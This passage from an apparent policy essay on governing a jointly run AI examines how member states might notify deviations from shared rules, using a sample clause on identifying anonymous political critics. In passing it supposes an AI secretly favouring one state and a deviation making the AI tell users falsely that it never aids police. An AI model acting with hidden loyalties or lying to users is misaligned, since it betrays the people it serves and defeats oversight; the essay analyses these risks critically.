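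A separate model would not solve the problem of secret loyalty or misuse. An AI that secretly favors one member benefits that member by working against the others. One that helps a single government's agents break into power grids can be used against grids in any country, and a criminal might pose as an agent to use it.

A deviation that makes the rules on misuse stricter is safer. If a state wants the AI to refuse all cybersecurity requests at home, most of the harm falls on its own companies. But the word "stricter" can be misleading, because a government could also use it for a refusal to discuss official corruption, much as the Commission used it for its replacement for CORSIA's offsets.

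### A sample clause

A clause on government critics, with a notice modeled on ICAO's form, might look like this:

Under Clause 12, the AI does not help anyone identify the author of an anonymous political post. State 2 has notified a deviation under which the AI helps State 2's police identify the author if a court in State 2 has ordered it. The deviation is in Category C, less protective. State 2 gave its national law on criminal procedure as the reason and has no planned date of compliance.

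If the author lives in State 2, the deviation works as written, though State 9 may object. It causes a problem if the author is an exile living in State 9. The members could limit the deviation to authors who live in State 2, but the AI often can't tell where an anonymous author lives until it has identified them. If the author turns out to live elsewhere, the AI has already done what Clause 12 forbids.

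The AI would also have to recognize a genuine court order. The operator could restrict the deviation to a secure system for State 2's police and log every request. That would keep out most impostors, but it would not help the exile, since the police could be using the system as the court intended.

Suppose a journalist in State 2 asks the AI whether it ever helps police identify anonymous authors. If it says yes, the deviation is public, as a notified deviation should be. State 2 might then notify a second deviation, under which the AI tells users in State 2 that it never gives such help. The other members would have to refuse that notice, because it changes the honesty clause as well as Clause 12.

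State 2 could withdraw both notices and give its police a separate national tool. Clause 12 would then apply to the joint AI everywhere, but the members would still have to decide whether the joint AI could help State 2's engineers build that tool.
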